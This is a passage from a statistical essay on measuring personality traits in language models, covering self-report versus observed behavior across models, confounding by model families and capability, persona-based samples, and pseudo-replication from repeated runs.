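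The largest of the 25 correlations, between boldness and extraversion, was .53. None was significant after Holm's correction, which guards against chance findings when a researcher runs many tests. With 25 tests, the largest correlation must reach *p* = .05/25 = .002, which requires a correlation of about .59 in a sample of 25 models. A true correlation of .50 would usually miss that threshold, so Contreras reads the matrix as a rough description rather than a set of tests.

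The .53 may itself come from a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. The full extraversion scale had almost no internal consistency (.17), so Contreras kept only the items on which agreement means more extraversion. His boldness score also increases only when a model agrees with an item.

### Self-report against observed behavior

For the main comparison, Contreras sent 20 ordinary user requests, four per factor, to each of the 25 models five times, which gave 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them on all five traits, and three LLM judges rated all 2,500. He then correlated the averages across the models.

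| Factor | What a high score should mean | Self-report with human ratings | Human with judge ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | stays in scope, withholds judgment | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | is original, confident and opinionated | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | .40 | .53 |
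| Mean | | .09 | .51 |

The right-hand column shows that people and LLM judges agree moderately well about how the models differ. A good questionnaire would therefore have differences to detect, which makes the low correlations with self-report informative. Guardedness is the clearest failure because observers agreed on it most. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model (1.98 standard deviations below the mean), while the human raters placed it slightly above average. After correcting for measurement noise, the correlations with self-report remain low for every factor except verbosity.

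An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation for guardedness, but Contreras had averaged items that pointed in opposite directions. The correlation disappeared when he corrected the scoring. Since each model contributes only one score per trait, such a mistake changes every data point.

Verbosity is a partial exception, with a correlation of .40 between self-reports and human ratings, though self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small OpenAI model, lies 3.72 standard deviations below the mean in self-reported verbosity and 1.77 below it in the human ratings. A correlation is the sum of the products of standardized scores divided by *N* − 1, so this model contributes about 6.58 / 24 = .27 of the .40.

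### What 25 cases can resolve

Fisher's formula gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation. It converts *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), which has a standard error of 1/√(*N* − 3). For *r* = .40 and *N* = 25, *z* is .424 and the standard error is .213. The 95% interval for *z* runs from .006 to .842, which converts back to correlations of .01 to .69. Within that range, self-reported and observed verbosity could be almost unrelated or could agree as well as two good measures of the same trait.

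| Number of independent models | 95% interval around an observed *r* of .40 |
|---|---|
| 15 | −.14 to .76 |
| 25 | .01 to .69 |
| 50 | .14 to .61 |
| 100 | .22 to .55 |

Contreras used a bootstrap, which recomputes the correlation in thousands of samples drawn with replacement from the 25 models. His interval for verbosity, −.18 to .70, includes zero and is wider than the one from Fisher's formula. GPT-5.4 Nano is probably one reason, since about 36% of such samples do not contain it. Fisher's formula assumes normally distributed scores and does not account for extreme cases, so the bootstrap interval is more believable here.

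A study of this size is also likely to miss real relations. A true correlation of .40 will reach significance only about half the time in a panel of 25 models. An 80% chance of detecting it requires 47 models by Fisher's formula, or about 50 according to Contreras. A true correlation of .30 would take about 85 models and one of .20 about 194, more than most studies can assemble. The average over the five factors is estimated more precisely than the value for any single factor. Its interval runs from −.07 to .18, so a moderate average agreement between self-report and human ratings is unlikely, at least for models like these.

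### Why related models are not independent cases

All these figures assume independent cases, but models from one developer tend to have similar scores. Suppose a panel contains equally large families of *m* models. Let *c* be the correlation between siblings' scores on the questionnaire, and *c′* the same for the behavioral task. If the two measures are in fact unrelated, the observed correlation varies by chance about as much as it would in a panel of this many independent models:

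- effective number of models ≈ *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *c* · *c′*)

The product matters because siblings produce a misleading correlation only if they resemble each other on both measures. In Contreras's panel, four developers supply 12 of the 25 models and the other 13 supply one each. When families differ in size like this, the number of sibling pairs (each counted twice) divided by *N* replaces *m* − 1, which gives 26/25 = 1.04. If siblings correlated at .80 on both measures, the panel would carry about as much information as 15 independent models, and the interval around .40 would include zero.

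The effective sample size shrinks more in large panels. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models from 49 families, about five per family. With the same invented similarity of .80 and families of equal size, they would be worth about 69 independent models.

Contreras's scores show how one family of models can create a correlation. Across all 25 models, self-reported responsiveness and deference correlate at .43. Anthropic's three Claude models have the three highest scores on responsiveness and three of the four highest on deference. Without them, the correlation across the other 22 models is about .14. Most of the correlation therefore comes from the Claude models, which tend to disagree with statements on both scales. A family can also hide a correlation if its members score high on one measure and low on the other.

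Contreras checked for this by leaving out each developer's models in turn. In 13 of the 17 repeated factor analyses, every factor had a congruence of at least .90 with the original. The lowest congruence was .611, for verbosity without OpenAI's four models, which fits the unusual position of GPT-5.4 Nano. When he applied the same check to the correlations with behavior, none of .20 or more in size changed sign, but the verbosity correlation ranged from .20 to .47 depending on which developer was left out.

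Such checks show whether one family is responsible for a result. They don't widen the confidence intervals to account for all the families together, and Contreras's bootstrap resampled models, not developers. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, resampled whole families, so models from the same family entered or left each sample together. This is better when a panel has enough families, but it still treats different developers as independent, which they may not be. *Beyond "AI Language"* points out that several developers may buy text from the same suppliers, so a change in that text could alter otherwise unrelated models in similar ways.

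### General capability as a common cause

Models also differ greatly in general capability, which can affect almost any score. If *C* is capability, the correlation between two measures *X* and *Y* is:

- *r*(*X*, *Y*) = *r*(*X*, *C*) · *r*(*Y*, *C*) + *p* · √(1 − *r*(*X*, *C*)²) · √(1 − *r*(*Y*, *C*)²)

Here *p* is the partial correlation, the correlation between *X* and *Y* that remains after removing what capability predicts in each. Suppose capability correlates at .60 with how cautious models say they are and at .60 with their scores on a task that measures cautious conduct. The two measures will then correlate at .36 even if *p* is zero. If capability instead correlates at −.60 with the task scores, the first term is −.36, and a partial correlation of .56 would leave the two measures almost uncorrelated (−.36 + .56 × .64 ≈ 0).

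Desai and colleagues provide evidence that capability has this kind of influence. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule, and correlated the model rankings from each benchmark. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. One would expect this if all the benchmarks mainly measured general capability.

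The influence also extends to measures of other concepts. BBQ-accuracy is meant to detect social bias, but its model rankings resembled those of reasoning benchmarks more than those of other bias benchmarks. A researcher who used it as one of two methods for measuring bias could get a low convergent correlation because it partly measures reasoning, or a high one because the other method does too. There was also ordinary method variance, since benchmarks with the same answer format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

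Whether to control for capability depends on the claim. A company that wants to predict which model will act cautiously can use the ordinary correlation, because it doesn't need to know why the prediction works. A researcher who claims that a questionnaire measures caution should also report the partial correlation, and should include models of similar capability that differ in caution. Comparing coarse groups of models is not enough. Contreras found no significant differences in self-report between size classes, countries of origin or architectures, but with so few models in each group he could have detected only very large differences.

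### How much difference there is to measure

A correlation across models also requires that the models differ reliably on the trait. Zierahn and colleagues doubt that they do, at least on the Big Five. They found that the original human questionnaire items did not make sense for language models, though adapted items could. When they then gave the best questionnaire to their 244 models, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores.

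This figure alone doesn't make a study impossible. If the other 97% were random noise, averaging 300 answers per model would still give a reliability of .90, by the Spearman-Brown formula. Their other main result is a harder problem, because four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least .92. To satisfy Campbell and Fiske's strictest comparison, a convergent correlation for one of these traits would have to exceed .92, and different methods rarely agree that closely. Zierahn and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found that this training moved the scores toward socially desirable traits. If most developers train for the same desirable character, models should differ little from each other and the traits should be hard to tell apart.

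Kriegmair and Wulff reach a more hopeful conclusion with a different kind of test. They asked ten models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how positive, how concrete or how masculine a word is, and collected about 75 million ratings. They divided each rating into five parts:

- rating = overall mean + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The word part is what all models agree on, and it accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average. The model part is a model's bias toward giving every word higher or lower ratings. The interaction part is what remains of a model's rating of a particular word after removing the consensus and the model's bias. Kriegmair and Wulff call this machine individuality, and it accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for positivity to 34.0% for gender association. In simulated data without this interaction, the same analysis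 never attributed more than 0.033% of the variance to it.

The differences between models were also consistent across scales. A model's peculiarities on 13 scales predicted its peculiarities on the remaining scale better than other models' peculiarities did. Ten models are too few to show how such differences are distributed among models in general, but the large number of words makes it hard to dismiss them as chance.

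This is consistent with the 3% that Zierahn and colleagues found, because a questionnaire score keeps a different part of the variance. If a model's peculiarities are unrelated from item to item, averaging over 100 items divides the variance of the interaction by 100, from 16.9% to about 0.17%, but doesn't reduce the model's general bias. A plain average over items therefore discards most of what is individual about a model and keeps its tendency to choose high or low numbers.

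In a balanced scale, half of the items are written in each direction, so the bias raises half of the item scores, lowers the other half, and cancels out. The part of the interaction that follows the direction of the items remains, for example when a model accepts statements that describe caution and rejects those that describe recklessness. Only that part should be called a trait. A panel study should therefore use scales that are still balanced after item selection, which Contreras's are not. It is unknown whether the remaining differences would predict behavior, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave the same question open for the individuality they found in word ratings.

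## Using many personas of one model as the sample

Independent models are scarce, but a researcher with one model and a list of character descriptions can collect data on hundreds of personas within days and give each of them every test. The researcher also writes or selects the descriptions, so differences among the personas start out as differences among prompts. What a correlation across personas can show therefore depends on what the prompts contain.

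### What goes into the prompt

The most direct way to make a persona is to state its traits. Serapio-García and colleagues assembled 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for low and high extraversion, and combined them with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to set a trait at one of nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models they tried this on, questionnaire scores followed the stated level closely, with an average rank correlation of at least .80. That is a good demonstration of control, but the stated trait and the measured trait can be nearly the same words. One of the two questionnaires in their study asks whether the respondent is talkative. (They used the other one to check the effect of the adjectives.)

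A persona can be a biography that describes a character's life and leaves the model to fill in the traits. For their main study, Serapio-García and colleagues took 50 short biographies from PersonaChat, an existing dialogue dataset. One character likes mushroom ravioli, has never met his or her father and works in an animal shelter. The biographies are supposed to be generic, but several state traits. One character is "usually very shy", another has a reputation for being organized, and a third likes to blame other people.

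A name is shorter still, but it lets the model draw on whatever it learned in training about that person or character. Removing the name doesn't always prevent this. Zhang and colleagues removed the names from quotations by real public figures and fictional characters, then gave the quotations to models. Self-reports agreed better with scenario choices for the real people (.81) than for the fictional characters (.68). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models already knew more about the real people.

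Past conversations are the natural source for simulating ordinary users. The prompt can include a whole conversation, or a description or list of attributes that another model has drawn from it. Most of what people type to a chatbot is about a task, so the answering model has to guess the user's personality from little evidence.

Researchers can also build personas from records of real people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) built 14,000 personas, each from one respondent to the European Social Survey. Every prompt lists 31 of that respondent's recorded attributes: country, nine facts such as age, education and health, and 21 ratings of personal values, such as how much the respondent cares about following rules. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) gave models each of 272 Taiwanese students' answers to one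 psychological questionnaire and had the models answer six other questionnaires as that student.

### Fifty biographies and 1,250 profiles

Serapio-García and colleagues (preprint 2023; *Nature Machine Intelligence* 2025) wanted enough variation within one model to test whether two personality questionnaires agree. They combined each of 50 biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five wordings of the rating scale, which gave 1,250 response profiles per model. They presented each item in a separate prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

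Every model answered the BFI-44, which Contreras also used, and the IPIP-NEO, which measures the same five traits with 300 items. Serapio-García and colleagues correlated the two sets of scores across the 1,250 profiles, separately for each model. (Whether two questionnaires count as two methods is a separate question.) They required an average convergent correlation of at least .60. For discriminant validity, they subtracted each trait's average absolute correlation with the other traits on the other questionnaire from its convergent correlation, and required these differences to average at least .40.

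| Instruction-tuned model | Mean convergent correlation | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | .69 | .23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .51 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | .87 | .48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | .82 | .29 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | .80 | .40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .28 |
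| GPT-4o mini | .81 | .38 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .48 |

Five of the twelve models reach .40. The rule is more lenient than Campbell and Fiske's criteria because it leaves out the heterotrait-monomethod correlations, which are the hardest to exceed. It also allows fairly strong correlations between traits. GPT-4o passes easily, even though its figures imply that different traits correlated at about .42 in absolute value across the two questionnaires (.90 − .48).

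These models are now old and their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the comparison with base models is of more lasting use. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no instruction tuning, the further training that teaches it to follow instructions. The six base models in the study had average convergent correlations between −.01 and .05. Llama 2 70B scored .00, while its instruction-tuned version scored .82 with the same biographies and questionnaires. So the convergence in this design seems to depend on the model's ability to follow an instruction to play a persona. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms behind instruction-following also help models emulate personality.

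The effective sample is also smaller than 1,250. Rewording the rating scale doesn't create a new character, and some of the 50 biographies are near-duplicates, including two of a widowed photographer with the same plans for a music video. If most of the variation comes from the biographies, the relevant sample size is at most 50. For Llama 2-Chat 70B's correlation of .82, Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of .80 to .84 with 1,250 independent cases, but .70 to .89 with 50. Serapio-García and colleagues recognized this problem when they judged conventional factor analysis inappropriate, partly because the personas are copies combined with different instructions and so lack the random individual variation that the analysis requires.

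### Self-report against behavior across personas

Zhang and colleagues used newer models and compared self-report with something closer to behavior. Their 75 documented personas (40 fictional characters and 35 real public figures) come from the Personality Database, a website where users vote on personalities. The other two sets contain 100 personas each, with every persona taken from a single conversation in WildChat or LMSYS, two public collections of chatbot logs. Four models played the personas: GLM-5.1, Hy3-preview, gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b.

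Zhang and colleagues scored each persona on six facets, which are narrower traits within the Big Five, such as assertiveness and productiveness. The self-report score is the median of five administrations, with the items in a different order each time. They correlated this score across personas with the scores from scenario choices and from free text rated by an LLM judge, then averaged the correlations over facets, models and kinds of prompt.

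| Personas | Self-report with scenario choices | Self-report with judged free text |
|---|---|---|
| Documented characters and figures | .80 | .71 |
| WildChat conversations | .79 | .67 |
| LMSYS conversations | .69 | .59 |

These persona-level correlations are far higher than the average of .09 that Contreras found between self-report and human ratings across models. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different units of analysis and different instruments.

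To compare kinds of prompt, Zhang and colleagues also correlated the six self-reported facet scores with the six behavioral ones within each persona, then averaged the correlations over personas. The table gives these averages for the documented personas. The last column compares behavior with the website's ratings instead of self-report, and its entries are averages of the published values for the four models.

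| What the prompt contains | Approximate length in tokens | Behavior with self-report | Behavior with website ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and stated traits | 364 | .92 | .89 |
| Name only | 29 | .85 | .69 |
| Encyclopedia passages without the name | 11,683 | .81 | .62 |
| Description written from quotations | 590 | .81 | .57 |
| Raw quotations | 2,325 | .74 | .52 |

Agreement is highest where the prompt states the traits. The amount of text doesn't explain how the prompts rank, since the encyclopedia passages are by far the longest prompts and do worse than a bare name.

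If nearly every character is more respectful than volatile, one character's self-report will correlate across the six facets with a different character's behavior. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing each behavioral profile with all 75 self-reports. The correct self-report was the best match 15% of the time for scenario choices and 10% for free text, against 1.3% by chance. On average, it ranked about 10th or 11th of 75 for scenarios and 15th for free text. The profiles therefore carry information about the particular persona, but much less than a correlation of .80 or .90 might suggest.

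Agreement between self-report and behavior also doesn't mean that either is accurate. When the prompt stated the traits, self-reports correlated at .95 with the website ratings, but the stated traits came from those same ratings, so the self-reports mostly repeated the prompt. When the prompt instead contained quotations, or descriptions written from them, the correlation fell to about .30. The ratings are coarse, which lowers this figure somewhat. Still, the models apparently portrayed a questionable version of each character consistently across the questionnaire and the behavioral tests.

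### The choice of personas can set the correlation

Suppose the prompts assign each persona a level *T* of some trait, and that the model follows the prompt in both methods:

- *X* = *c* + *T* + *E*
- *Y* = *c′* + *T* + *E′*

The constants *c* and *c′* are the model's usual scores on the two methods, and *E* and *E′* are independent errors with a variance of 1. The covariance between *X* and *Y* is Var(*T*), and each score has a variance of Var(*T*) + 1, so the correlation is:

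- *r* = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + 1)

| Standard deviation of *T* | Var(*T*) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | .20 |
| 1 | 1 | .50 |
| 2 | 4 | .80 |
| 3 | 9 | .90 |

The model, the instruments and the errors are the same in every row. A designer whose personas are "a bit cautious" or "a bit reckless" may get .20, while one whose personas are "extremely cautious" or "extremely reckless" may get .80. Each number is correct for its own set of personas, but it depends on that set as well as on the questionnaire.

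Since one model plays all the personas, its own tendency adds the same amount to every score and cannot affect a correlation. A reckless model and a very careful one would produce the same correlations if they followed the prompts equally well. A high correlation across personas is therefore compatible with any default behavior, and may show only that the model followed the prompts.

A designer can produce good discriminant validity in the same way. In a further experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues set all five traits at once, using 32 profiles that covered every combination of high and low levels. The prompted traits are therefore uncorrelated across the profiles. If the model follows the prompts, the heterotrait correlations will be close to zero, and the measures will pass Campbell and Fiske's comparisons whether or not the traits are distinct in the model's ordinary behavior.

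If the error variance stays the same, a correlation from one set of personas can be converted to another. Let *k* be the trait variance in the target population divided by the trait variance in the study:

- *r′* = *k* · *r* / (*k* · *r* + 1 − *r*)

A correlation of .80 becomes .50 in a population with a quarter of the variance. The same arithmetic applies to the facet profiles in Zhang and colleagues' study, except that the relevant spread is among a persona's six scores rather than among personas. A rise from .74 to .92 requires about four times the variance, or twice the standard deviation. Prompts that state traits could produce this rise simply by making the characters more extreme.

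### When consistent role-play is the goal

These objections don't apply to studies of role-play. Developers use simulated users to test and train assistants, and a simulated user who claims to be assertive but gives in at the first disagreement is a poor test. Such a study should measure how consistently the model follows the prompt, and the model's default personality is irrelevant.

High correlations are not guaranteed either. On the documented personas, self-reported creative imagination correlated with scenario choices at .91 when the prompt stated the traits, but only .48 to .59 with the other four kinds of prompt. On the LMSYS personas, the same correlation for productiveness was .66 when the prompt used the raw conversation and .60 when it used a free description, but .41 and .43 when it used attributes extracted by a separate procedure. A developer can use such results to find which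 traits a simulator fails to express and which step of persona construction is responsible.

This defense seems right to me only as far as it goes, which is to claims about consistency.

A simulator can be consistent because the description made scattered information easier to use, or because it replaced a complicated person with a simpler character who is easier to play. Zhang and colleagues accept both explanations and do not claim that a more consistent simulator resembles the user more closely.

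### What persona variance consists of

Suchecki and Florès provide the most detailed evidence on where differences between personas come from, because each persona has a human counterpart who answered the same 15 attitude questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered each question in a separate call, so they could not use a persona's earlier answers to make its later ones consistent.

To measure how stable the answers were, Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer every question three times for 1,000 of the personas. The intraclass correlation, the share of variance due to stable differences between personas, averaged .825 across the 15 questions and ranged from .645 for interest in politics to .947 for personal responsibility for climate change. In a study of people, such figures would suggest dependable individual differences.

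In their main analysis, they predicted the answers of all 14,000 personas from the 31 attributes in the prompt. The table splits the variance of the answers into the part these attributes predict and the rest, scaled so that the variance of the human answers is 1.

| Who answered | Predicted from the attributes | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .192 | .808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .617 | .255 | .872 |
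| GPT-5-mini | .468 | .147 | .615 |

Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. The attributes explain about a fifth of the variation among people but most of the variation among personas. For GPT-5-mini, the small remainder is mostly noise, since variation between repeated calls comes to .098. That is only 12% of the variation among people that the attributes leave unexplained, so asking the same persona again does not reproduce the individual differences that the description leaves out.

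The stability figure depends on this exaggerated spread. GPT-5-mini's stable variance in the repeated calls was about .518 (.616 total variance minus .098 noise). If the stable variance were only .192, the amount the same attributes predict among people, and the noise stayed the same, the intraclass correlation would be about .66.

The models also rely heavily on attributes that resemble the question. For GPT-5-mini, the rating for caring about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in personal responsibility for climate change, compared with 25% among people. When Suchecki and Florès deleted the three most influential attributes for each question, the predictable variance fell from .427 to .230. Much of a persona's apparent attitude therefore restates a few lines of its description.

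Their results also bear on discriminant validity. They report a participation ratio, which estimates how many independent dimensions a set of answers contains. For *n* questions it equals:

- participation ratio = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *q*)

Here *q* is the average squared correlation between different questions. The ratio was 9.67 for people, 5.31 for GPT-5-mini and 5.03 for Gemini. Solving for *q* and taking the square root gives a typical correlation of about .20 among people, .36 for GPT-5-mini and .38 for Gemini. Heterotrait-monomethod correlations across personas can be nearly twice as large as in the human data. People's answers are noisier, which weakens correlations and probably explains some of the gap.

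Hsu and colleagues corrected for such noise and still found exaggeration. They correlated the models' answers with the students' real scores on other scales, then compared these correlations with those in the students' own data. A slope of 1 would mean the correlations were equally strong. The smallest models had slopes below 1, while the largest, Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, reached 1.53. After the researchers corrected for measurement error in the human data, models with at least 7 billion parameters had slopes between 1.19 and 1.39. The evidence comes from one student sample and fairly small models, but it shows how a persona acquires traits that its prompt doesn't mention. The model infers them from the traits in the prompt, using associations that resemble human ones but are too strong.

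### Checks for a study across personas

A researcher who wants to show more than that the model follows its prompt should start by removing trait words from the persona descriptions. These include anything that repeats or paraphrases a questionnaire item, a scenario option or a judge's scoring guide, and stray phrases such as "usually very shy". Removing them reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. After Suchecki and Florès deleted the three strongest attributes, the variance predicted by the other 28 rose from .184 to .230, because GPT-5-mini relied more on them.

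It also helps to hold out traits by specifying some in the prompts and measuring others. However, a held-out trait can converge across methods only because the model infers it from the specified traits. Suppose the prompts vary only assertiveness, with a variance of 4, and the model gives each persona half a unit of creativity for every unit of assertiveness. With an error variance of 1 in each method, creativity scores from the two methods correlate at 1/2 = .50, although no prompt mentions creativity. But creativity in one method correlates with assertiveness in the other at 2/√(5 × 2) = .63. This heterotrait correlation is higher than the convergent one, which indicates that the creativity scores reflect assertiveness rather than a separate trait.

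The spread of personas should match that of the population the claim is about. Sampling real survey records helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the spread of scores will match too. Suchecki and Florès based their personas on real respondents, and the answers still varied too much on some questions and too little on others. On whether children should learn obedience, the personas' attributes alone produced more variance in both models' answers than the total variance in the human answers. On interest in politics, GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" for 89% of personas. The researcher therefore has to compare the variance of the scores with human data for each trait, and can then use the conversion formula above to see how much the difference matters.

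Finally, the study should include several models, with the correlations computed separately for each. Zhang and colleagues' averages for raw WildChat conversations ranged from .74 for Hy3-preview to .88 for GLM-5.1, so a study of only one of these models could have given a different impression. Using several models also makes it possible to take the self-report from a separate model, which Zhang and colleagues suggest as a way to remove the variance from using one model for everything. If one model's self-reports predict a second model's behavior as well as they predict the first model's own behavior, the agreement must come from what the two models share, which is the prompt and a common idea of how such a character behaves.

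## Using repeated runs and shared conversations

A persona prompt creates differences in a model's answers on purpose. A researcher can also keep the prompt the same, query one model several hundred times, and get somewhat different answers each time. This is the easiest way to collect many rows of data, and the rows look just like those from a survey of people. For most purposes, though, the researcher should average the runs, because differences between them mainly indicate how precisely the researcher has measured the model.

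### What changes from one run to the next

Runs of the same prompt differ only through the random choice of words. The temperature setting controls how often less probable words come up, and the seed fixes the random numbers used to choose them. A high caution score on one run is therefore due to chance rather than a more cautious copy of the model, and the next run will probably score closer to the average.

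Researchers often vary the order of the items and the wording of the instructions as well. These changes can have lasting effects, since a particular wording may push the answers in the same direction every time. Wang and colleagues found that models answered inconsistently when the questionnaire items were reworded. More runs with one wording do not average out such an effect. If wordings add a variance of *v* and random draws add a variance of *s*, a model's average over *w* wordings with *k* runs each has this error variance:

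- error variance = *v* / *w* + *s* / (*w* · *k*)

If *v* = .04 and *s* = .16 (invented values), thirty runs with one wording give an error variance of .045. Six runs with each of five wordings, also thirty runs in total, give .013.

The researcher should collect responses to all the wordings in the same period. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* compared two wordings, but used one in April 2026 and the other in June, so changes to the models may explain part of the difference in responses.

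### Why 750 rows can be worth 31

Suppose a researcher runs 25 models 30 times each on a questionnaire and a behavioral task, then correlates the two scores across all 750 rows. Statistical software will treat the rows as 750 independent cases, even though they come from only 25 models. This error is called pseudo-replication.

With standardized scores, a correlation is roughly the average of the products *xy* over all *n* rows. If the two measures are unrelated, rows from different models add nothing to its variance beyond what independent cases would. But each row also has *k* − 1 companions from its own model. They resemble it by *ρ*ₓ on the questionnaire and *ρ*ᵧ on the task, where *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, now taken between models instead of personas. The variance of the correlation is therefore:

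- variance of *r* ≈ [1 + (*k* − 1) · *ρ*ₓ · *ρ*ᵧ] / *n*

The part in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. It is the same correction as for families of related models, with runs in place of siblings. With 30 runs and intraclass correlations of .9, the design effect is 1 + 29 × .81 = 24.5, so the 750 rows provide about as much information as 31 independent rows.

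| Intraclass correlation of both measures | Design effect | Independent rows that 750 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| .1 | 1.3 | 581 |
| .5 | 8.3 | 91 |
| .9 | 24.5 | 31 |
| 1 | 30 | 25 |

Software that counts 750 cases will report any correlation above about .07 as significant at the 5% level. With intraclass correlations of .9, two unrelated measures would exceed that value about 70% of the time.

The first row of the table needs some care. When only a tenth of the variance lies between models, the pooled correlation is more stable, but it mostly describes runs. For a claim about models, the simplest remedy is to average each model's runs and report a sample size of 25. (Contreras's weighting of runs served the same purpose.)

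### How stable runs are in practice

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures* gave seven questionnaires to nine models in Chinese and English, five times in each language, and submitted every item separately. Most models' answers were highly repeatable. Classifiers trained on the item answers from four of the five repeats correctly identified which model had produced the remaining one about 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

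This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that models' scores fluctuate more than people's. The two studies used different models, questionnaires and instructions, so each finding could hold under its own conditions. Researchers should measure stability again for each new panel.

Calculating the design effect requires a stability figure based on the variance between models on a single trait. The 2026 study's item-level intraclass correlations are easy to mistake for this figure, but the study calculated them within one model at a time, across questionnaire items. A model that always accepts kind statements and rejects cruel ones will therefore get a high value, even if every other model answers identically.

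The study uses repeated runs well in one analysis and doubtfully in another. To test whether these particular nine models differ, it appropriately compared the differences between them with the variation between repeats, and found differences on 19 of 20 traits. To map how the traits relate to one another, it correlated them across all 90 combinations of model, language and repeat, and kept correlations of at least .30 that were significant after correction. If the intraclass correlations were .9, these 90 rows, ten per model, would be equivalent to only about 11 independent cases. A correlation of .30 has a *p*-value of .004 with 90 independent cases and about .37 with 11. The study rightly interprets the resulting network only descriptively.

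The study did average the runs before comparing three models from Chinese providers with six from elsewhere. Nine models can be split into groups of three and six in 84 ways, so the smallest possible *p*-value was 1/84, or .012. With the study's correction for 20 traits, at least five traits would have to reach that minimum before any of them counted as significant. Counting each model once can leave very little statistical power, but treating repeated runs as separate rows would not have added any.

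### A factor analysis of one model's answers

Some researchers deliberately treat a model's repeated responses as a population. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, recruited 401 people in Britain and collected 401 responses from each of three GPT models. They set the temperature for each response at random between 0 and 1. After exclusions, they kept 365 people, 399 responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 387 from GPT-4 and 401 from GPT-4 Turbo.

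Each response covered two questionnaires. The HEXACO-60 measures six broad personality traits, including honesty-humility, and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale measures four unpleasant ones, such as sadistic cruelty. Peereboom and colleagues reasoned that if the models had the same traits as people, the items should form the same factors.

GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in all 401 responses, which made factor analysis impossible. GPT-3.5 Turbo's and GPT-4's answers to the dark-trait items shared too little variance to justify factor analysis. On the HEXACO-60, the expected six-factor model fitted the human data only moderately well. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it produced impossible correlations above 1 between factors, and for GPT-4 the calculation did not reach a solution.

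An exploratory analysis, which derives factors from the data, gave mostly arbitrary groups of items. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, whatever trait they belonged to. One would expect this if some responses used higher numbers than others regardless of content, because those responses would tend to score lower on all reverse-scored items. Peereboom and colleagues also collected 401 new responses at each of ten fixed temperatures and still found no sensible structure.

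These results are good evidence that random variation within each of two GPT models does not follow the structure of human traits. They provide little evidence about whether models differ in honesty, because each analysis included only one model. In a sample of near-copies, a perfectly stable trait has no variance, so it cannot form a factor. Peereboom and colleagues assumed that a model resembles a population, but they acknowledge that if it resembles an individual instead, nobody can estimate a factor structure from it.

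They add that even an individual's scores should show the correlations found across people, such as a negative one between honesty-humility and the dark traits. This does not follow, since correlations within one person can differ from those between people, even in sign. The observed correlations are also hard to interpret. They were about .41 in GPT-3.5 Turbo and between −.22 and −.24 in GPT-4, compared with −.33 to −.57 in people. The negative values in GPT-4 resemble those in people, but the varying temperature could have produced them. If a higher temperature moves answers toward the middle of the scale, high honesty scores fall and low cruelty scores rise, so the two correlate negatively without any underlying trait.

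### Runs from separate conversations have no partners

Peereboom and colleagues correlated answers that came from the same response. A multitrait-multimethod study also has to correlate a questionnaire with another method, such as a task. If a researcher gives one model the questionnaire in 30 conversations and the task in 30 others, any pairing of questionnaire runs with task runs is arbitrary, so the expected correlation across runs is zero.

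Matching the seeds doesn't help much, because the same random numbers lead to unrelated choices once the prompts differ. Kocielnik and colleagues gave models the same Big Five questionnaire in two conversations with the same temperature, seed and standing instruction, and these matched settings evidently did not reproduce the same "individual". Within a model, the two sets of scores correlated at .01 for openness, .02 for extraversion, .03 for conscientiousness, .07 for agreeableness and .10 for neuroticism.

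Such low reliabilities limit how well the questionnaire can predict behavior in another conversation. A correlation between two measures cannot normally exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With a reliability of .10, neuroticism could correlate at no more than about .32 with even a perfectly measured behavior, and openness at no more than .10. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that noise does not explain the Big Five's failure to predict behavior, because the scales were internally consistent. But internal consistency measures agreement among items answered in one conversation. For neuroticism under varied settings, it averaged .72 across models, even though scores in one conversation hardly predicted scores in the next.

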